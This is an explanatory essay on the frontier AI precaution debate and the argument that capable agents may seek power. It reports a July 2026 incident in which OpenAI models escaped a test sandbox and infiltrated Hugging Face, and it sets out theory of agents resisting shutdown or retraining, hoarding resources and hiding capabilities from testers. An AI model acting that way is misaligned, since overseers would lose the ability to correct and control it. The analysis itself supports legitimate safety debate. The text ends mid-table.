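# Precaution in frontier AI development, and whether the power-seeking worry is overblown

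## What is in dispute

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including both the models and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program will read the files, edit the code, run the tests and try again, without a person approving each step. Only a few companies make the leading systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

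Some of the people who run those companies think that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Others with equally good credentials think the fear is baseless. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written on a mandate from governments, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Rules made early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, and what to do in the meantime is in dispute.

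### Where restraint could apply

A developer or a government can hold a model back at any of several stages. The first is training, in which the developer runs an enormous computation over text and other data to produce the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer's own staff then use the model, often well before any customer sees it. A restricted release gives access to selected customers, and a general release gives it to anyone with an account. In both cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. An open-weights release publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call such models "open source", though a company can publish the weights and keep the training data and code to itself, as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) points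 out.

The stage at which precaution applies matters, because withholding a model from the public doesn't limit what it does inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a confined test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) describes the break-in as happening during testing, so a rule about release would not have applied. Internal use also worries Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because it speeds up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI systems now do much to build the next generation of AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 as a result.

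Companies have already held products back at the later stages. Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). After an ordinary release, a developer can still monitor how people use the model, cut off a customer or change what the model will do. Releasing the weights openly removes those options. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that after an uncontrolled release the matter is "entirely out of your hands", as quoted by NDTV.

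Restraint also varies in degree. A prohibition bans a kind of system, a pause halts work for a time, and pacing slows capability growth so that safety work can keep up. People can agree on "slowing down" and mean different things by it. Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei had asked for companies to improve the models more slowly, which is restraint at a much earlier stage.

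### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is scientific certainty about it. It developed in environmental policy, and its standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is weak precaution, because it rules out one excuse for delay and demands little else. It covers only grave threats and measures worth their cost, and states apply it "according to their capabilities".

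In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger form of precaution. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text calls for precautionary measures against threats to human health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It drops the words "serious" and "cost-effective" and, more importantly, moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. The Wingspread group did not write that every suspect activity must stop, but stopping is the natural consequence if the proponent has to prove safety and cannot yet do so. Strong precaution makes this explicit by requiring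 the activity to stop until its proponent shows that it is safe.

An example from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, helps show the difference between weak and strong precaution. A company wants to build a plant near a fragile habitat. Suppose the plant will discharge warm water into a river, and some studies suggest this harms the fish while others find no harm. With no precautionary rule, the regulator has to prove the harm before it can impose any requirements. Under weak precaution, the regulator can order a cooling pond now, at moderate cost, and the plant opens. Under strong precaution, the plant stays shut until the company shows that the discharge won't harm the fish.

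If good evidence arrives within a year, the two versions may lead to the same outcome. If the studies stay mixed for a decade, the town gets ten years of jobs and a cooling pond under the weak rule, while the strong rule leaves the field empty and the river undisturbed for that time. Evidence about the worst outcomes of frontier AI could easily stay mixed for a long time, so it matters a lot which version a person means by "precaution".

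### The worry about power

The worry about power-seeking is more specific than the worry that people could use AI to do harm or that AI systems could fail. It starts from a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it reach other goals.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different agents will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, because these serve almost any final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

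Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. A robot that guards its own off switch is a small example. The robot would also be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour do not match what its developers intended. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether real AI systems resemble the robot closely enough for the argument to apply.

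### From 2008 to the autumn of 2026

The argument is much older than the systems people now apply it to. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. Neither had anything like a modern AI agent to examine, and both reasoned about what a capable goal-seeker would do, however it was built.

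In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning later ones.

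On 22 October 2025, the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI vastly more capable than humans, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a pause. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI "safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. One count on the statement's website, which the institute runs, stood at 71,390 signatures.

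That is almost exactly strong precaution, since the ban holds until somebody shows that the technology is safe. But the ban is narrower than the headline suggests. It does not cover existing AI tools, and the institute speaks warmly in its press release of what such tools could do.

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI industry were calling for restraint. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic appealed in early June for development to be slowed or suspended, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in late July that developers might need to ease off voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing. Altman and Musk agreed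 within hours. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump called the alarm about AI "a hoax" in a live telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. A day later, Zuckerberg rejected calls for a co-ordinated slowdown, arguing in a post that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to make its own models safe (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

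### Three questions, and no fixed set of answers

People in this debate often treat three questions as one. Is the danger from power-seeking AI real? If it might be, is precaution the right response? And should developers publish the weights of their most capable models?

The answers are more independent than they look. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely can still oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead, and someone who thinks it unlikely can still support cheap safeguards, which are all the Rio text requires. Openness bears mostly on what people might do with a model once they can remove its safeguards, whereas the power-seeking argument concerns what a system might do without any malicious person behind it. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use and loss of control in separate categories of risk for this or a similar reason, and a person can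 worry about either without believing in the other.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs the company AMI Labs, told Fortune that the prospect of human extinction does not worry him in the least, as *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports. He directly opposed Amodei's call to slow down in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, which Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) covers. He does fear a different danger, a future in which a few systems mediate everything people read, as he explained in Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025). That fear is his chief reason for wanting models to be open, since restricting access would make the danger worse.

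Amodei accepts the danger and wants slower progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He disagrees with the signatories of the 2025 statement, who share his fear but want superintelligence banned until it is proven safe.

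Amodei's position on open-weight models is less hostile than his opponents claim. LeCun wrote on 22 November 2026 that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Four months earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and had described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. NDTV reports both remarks. LeCun's accusation does not fit Amodei's stated view, but which open models that view would allow depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. A low enough threshold would rule out open release of any model near the frontier.

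Some accept restraint by a single company but reject coordinated restraint. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that he would support any laboratory that slowed down because its own unreleased models frightened it, and that it needed nobody's permission to do so. Zuckerberg says much the same. Amodei considers coordination necessary because he thinks voluntary action by one firm would not be enough.

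The people who dismiss the danger also disagree about whether countries should compete or cooperate on AI. Trump opposes a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China, and in his words "whoever wins AI, wins". LeCun has proposed an international partnership in which countries would train models together and share the results.

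## The case for precaution

The people who want restraint disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but their best argument doesn't need it to be likely. It rests on how much would be lost and on nobody getting a second attempt. At its strongest the argument has four premises:

1. The harm would be irreversible, since nobody can undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
2. The harm is plausible enough that nobody can responsibly dismiss it.
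3. Trial and error, the ordinary way of making a technology safe, fails if the first serious error is final.
4. Those who impose a risk on other people should have to show that it is acceptably small.

It follows that developers should hold back the most dangerous systems until they can show that the systems are safe enough. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so the dispute is over the other premises. The premise that puts the burden of proof on developers matters most for policy, because it turns weak precaution into strong precaution. A government that accepts every other premise has good reason to require safeguards now, but no reason yet to halt development until someone proves it safe.

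### How improbable is improbable enough

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) with the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

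A simple expected-value calculation leads to the same rule, though Price gives no formula. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a thousand times larger and the cost stays the same, a probability a thousand times smaller is enough to justify acting.

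Institutions already put the burden of proof on the side whose error would do more harm. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one can kill. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price then asks what level of risk would be tolerable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That bound is generous,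 since a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people still means 800 deaths on average.

Published estimates of the danger are all far above Price's upper bound. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. At the low end, a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). People often cite that figure to calm the discussion, but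 it is about 38,000 times Price's upper bound.

Anyone who dismisses the power-seeking worry has to claim far more confidence than the sceptical forecasters do. Price doubts that the people who dismiss it have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

However, Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told readers of The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses, and she has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". If she is right, the 0.38% forecast isn't good evidence that the risk is above or below one in 10 million. Price's rule also needs some independent reason to think a danger is real, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would qualify. His reason is that leading scientists in the field, such as Stuart Russell, are worried, though he concedes that there are "major figures on both sides". The scientists' worry rests mostly on instrumental convergence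 and the behaviour of recent systems. If both turned out to be weak reasons, the size of the possible loss would not be enough to support the argument.

Another limit of Price's rule is that it covers which dangers to take seriously but not how to respond to them. People could fund research, inspect laboratories or shut them down. Price recommends a modest response, a research community that works on short-term and long-term risks together.

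### When the first serious error is final

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aircraft, but an AI accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, finds a precedent for OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 in the first nuclear test. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and they were right. But the test went ahead in July 1945, and in a report dated 1946, three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". OpenAI similarly concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own,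 noted that the risks needed more research, and released it.

Developers would answer that they test their models before release. Häggström gives three reasons why this isn't enough:

- No finite set of tests covers all the situations that a model will meet once millions of people use it. Users went on discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months.
- A model that can tell when it is being tested may hide what it can do, so the results are only trustworthy if the testers already know that the model isn't deceiving them.
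- Testers have to run the model in order to test it, and a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm at that point.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during testing, illustrates the last problem fairly directly. It also counts against the premise about trial and error, because the failure was serious but recoverable, and OpenAI and its rivals could study it and change their practices. If dangerous systems reliably fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, developers can learn from their mistakes.

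Defenders of precaution doubt that developers will learn the right lessons from small failures. Today's models are mostly weak enough for people to notice bad behaviour and correct it. A model much more capable than its supervisors might fail in ways that its predecessors never did, and the supervisors might not notice. Nobody has evidence about such models yet, so neither side can settle the point by experiment.

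### Risk without permission

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was imminent when he wrote in August 2025. He notes three differences. First, nobody knows the probability of disaster in the AI case. Second, the stakes are far larger on both sides, since a useful AI model is worth much more than five minutes and eight billion lives are worth much more than four. Third, the driver, unlike Altman, asked for permission. Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. That seems right for the missing permission but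 less clear for the stakes. The taxi story is persuasive largely because the benefit is trivial, whereas many people expect AI to cure diseases.

Häggström agrees that the acceptable level of risk cannot be zero. He reckons that even when he crosses a street, the chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe is greater than 10⁻³⁰. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause 8,000 deaths on average, which he considers a lot for one product. If the calculation also includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future, by one of Nick Bostrom's estimates, the average rises to 10 billion. Häggström doesn't base his case on either figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes, and he thinks that people alive today are reason enough to act.

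The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept. His own is 2%, because advanced AI might help against other threats to humanity. Häggström replies that no company should apply such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Real risks would not be independent, since a model that proves harmless is evidence about the next one. But each new model is also more capable, so the risk per release could just as well rise.

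Häggström judges the current risk to be in double digits. He accepts that others may contest this, and he thinks the burden is on developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy anything.

Häggström points out a limit to his own argument about consent. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, no large project would ever go ahead, but without that veto, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, an American election could not give consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria.

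People can object to the lack of consent without believing the high estimates. Véliz doubts the forecasts of extinction, yet she told The Irish Times that those who carry most of the risk "are not the ones making the decisions", and compared the people gambling with others' lives to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis.

### The argument from international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They reason that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction but generally accept that the risk is above zero. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones. They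 also rely on human rights law, which obliges states to protect life actively as well as to refrain from taking it.

They also argue that no existing law does this. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems and requires that people be able to switch off high-risk ones, but it does not address extinction. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm.

The argument's weakest point is its legal basis. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle. In 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to take a position on whether the principle was binding on all states. The right to life has a firmer basis in treaties, but of the two leading AI powers, only the United States has ratified the main one, the International Covenant on Civil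 and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

"Above zero" is also too low a threshold for a legal duty. According to Häggström, crossing the street carries an above-zero risk of global catastrophe. The duty needs some standard of plausibility, which brings back the dispute about whether the danger is real.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, states could satisfy the resulting duty to regulate in many ways. A law requiring companies to assess and report extreme risks might be enough. The argument doesn't require a state to ban superintelligence or pause training, so it supports weak precaution at most. Such a ruling would still help campaigners, because a government could no longer defend inaction by pointing to scientific uncertainty.

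### Prohibition

The strictest proposal is to outlaw superintelligence. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wrote that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In early September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted (UnHerd, 2026).

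The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban, and they correspond closely to the two moral arguments above. Scientific agreement on safety would meet the burden of proof, and public support would provide the missing consent.

Supporters of precaution often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the world survived the nuclear age through statecraft and luck, at times very narrowly, even though people controlled the weapons throughout. A superintelligent system would be a more powerful weapon that nobody controlled, and the commentary warns against relying on similar luck again.

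Some people who want a ban don't need the precautionary principle to justify it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that such systems would be lethal. They therefore expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Someone who believes this faces little uncertainty and would want a ban under any ordinary rule about preventing harm. The argument depends on each "very likely" being right, whereas Price's argument requires only that nobody can rule the outcome out.

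### A pause now

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that.

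Irving says the 50% is meant as a rough figure. It reflects several unresolved basic disagreements about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will be motivated to do and how people will respond. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve these until it is too late to change course, so he wants action before they are resolved.

Irving's technical worry is that models will overtake the people supervising them. AI companies plan to train good character into their models, have capable models help supervise other models, and monitor them all closely. Irving thinks this could work, but the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important ways and whose mistakes people can usually catch. Once models overtake their supervisors, they would increasingly supply the feedback used to train their successors.

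Irving's estimate of roughly 50% reflects uncertainty more than it measures a danger, so nobody should treat it as a finding. Another expert who found the same questions open could reasonably say 10%. That objection doesn't defeat the case for a pause, because 10% would also be intolerable under Price's rule.

Paul Christiano gives a similar but conditional estimate. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and led safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026. In three lectures in November, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will be more careful than that.

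Christiano favours slowing down early because he fears that weak security at the leading companies could let somebody steal a very powerful system or the methods behind it. A company might build such a system, notice a problem and delay its deployment, but the theft could still happen. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. On this view, companies cannot rely on stopping at the last moment, because they must do the security work before they can stop at all.

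### Pacing

For years, Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, mainly supported laws that required companies to be transparent. By June 2026, he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. In September, he added that companies must also slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change: the faster progress that has come from AI helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident. The incident did little damage, but he argues that a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

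Amodei thinks slowing down makes sense only if people use the time well. Current models are capable enough to cheat and deceive, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes have, to check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed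 to giving evaluators this access.

The November essay turns to legislation for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
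2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work could go on meanwhile, and an agency could extend the wait.
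5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, though they matter a great deal. The fifth principle amounts to a conditional ban, because a model above the threshold may not go ahead until it meets the safety standard. This could be as strict as the pause he rejects if the standards are demanding, but would change very little if they are lax.

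Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He therefore objects to treating AI development as a throw of the dice with fixed odds.

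The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution, thinks everything depends on that last claim and that Amodei asserts it without argument. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards mostly work for today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with it.

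This is the same disagreement as the one over trial and error. Amodei treats what researchers learn from current models as a guide to later ones, while Irving expects those lessons to fail when they matter most. They also start from opposite defaults. Amodei would stop if he became convinced that nobody could build AI safely, whereas strong precaution would let him continue only after he had shown that somebody can.

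### Precaution already in practice

Companies already practise a weak form of precaution, most clearly over biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had neither established nor ruled out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. It therefore applied stricter safeguards, with filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the weights. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it likewise had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of danger.

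Both decisions fit the Rio wording closely. The companies took affordable measures before they had proof, and the products still went on sale.

In 2026 companies held back more models. Anthropic withheld Mythos, saying that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", as quoted in The Spectator Australia. This case was different because the UK AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, so the doubt was mostly about what people would do with that capability. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that, some time after the July break-in, OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns.

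The most recent measures apply earlier, at training. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve alignment and the security of its weights, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if the improvements fall short. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, Diario TI reports. The company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work, and it is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. The shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose is more than four times as long.

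Anthropic describes these steps as experiments and has not promised to keep them, and the record of earlier voluntary limits is discouraging. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition grew, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Amodei himself says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

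## Why capable agents might seek power and resist shutdown

The case for precaution works only if the danger is plausible. The main reason to think it is plausible is that an AI agent can come into conflict with people just by having a goal that it could achieve better by staying switched on and controlling more of its surroundings. The agent doesn't have to hate people, or feel anything about them, for this to happen.

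The argument that capable agents might seek power and resist shutdown began informally in 2008. Later authors broke it into premises, gave each a probability, and turned parts of the argument into theorems. The theorems prove less than people often claim, but they are the best guide to when to expect this behavior.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. He argued that it would also break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He later gave one-sentence versions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), including that a chess player who would play better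 with extra resources should try to obtain them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent instrumental values. A value is convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading for these values because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Nobody would say that most people have a drive to file their tax returns; they file because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want.

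That definition makes a claim about what is useful to agents and a prediction about what they will do. The prediction follows from the claim only if agents notice what is useful and nothing else holds them back. Bostrom thought more intelligent agents would be more likely to notice. His critics focus on what might hold an agent back. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent can value power without wanting it enough to sacrifice humanity for it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that power is a convergent goal at all.

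Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to people who hope that a very intelligent system would be too wise to do terrible things for the sake of chess. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could be superb at all of these and care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

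### Four goals that serve almost any other

Survival is the simplest case. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, like Russell's robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The reasoning is weaker for software than for people, because a program that can copy itself can lose one copy with little harm to its goal, provided another copy keeps pursuing it. Bostrom therefore considers goal preservation, in a sense, more fundamental than survival.

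An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to having as few as possible, because it judges the change by its current goal and expects fewer paperclips to result. The same reasoning gives an agent a reason to resist retraining, which is how developers ordinarily correct a badly behaved model. Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might deliberately adopt keeping its promises as a final goal if others could verify the change and would then trust it in a deal. People also change their values on purpose, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to love it.

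Even an agent with a modest goal might keep gathering resources such as money, energy and computing power, which help with most goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent would keep going as long as it had nothing better to do and the downsides were negligible. For an agent that can't gather resources easily, or that has equally strong competitors, gathering more may not be worth the effort.

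A small OpenAI experiment illustrates the point about resources. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in their environment, though neither was rewarded for touching them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. However, the environment was very simple, and the researchers seem to have designed it to find out whether tool use would emerge.

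Self-improvement is useful because better reasoning leads to better decisions about almost anything, and better technology is useful for much the same reason. But an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to improve its own reasoning, and thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom thinks the incentive for self-improvement is strongest for an agent that could become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes.

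All four incentives therefore depend on what the agent would have to give up, and this makes good behaviour hard to interpret. An agent that wants to compute decimals of pi may cooperate with people for years because that gets it the most decimals. Bostrom writes that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if its situation changed and it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity.

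### From useful power to catastrophe

An incentive to gain power would lead to human extinction only if several other things also happened. The most careful attempt to spell these out is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
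| 1. Developers can affordably build agents that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such agents. | 80% |
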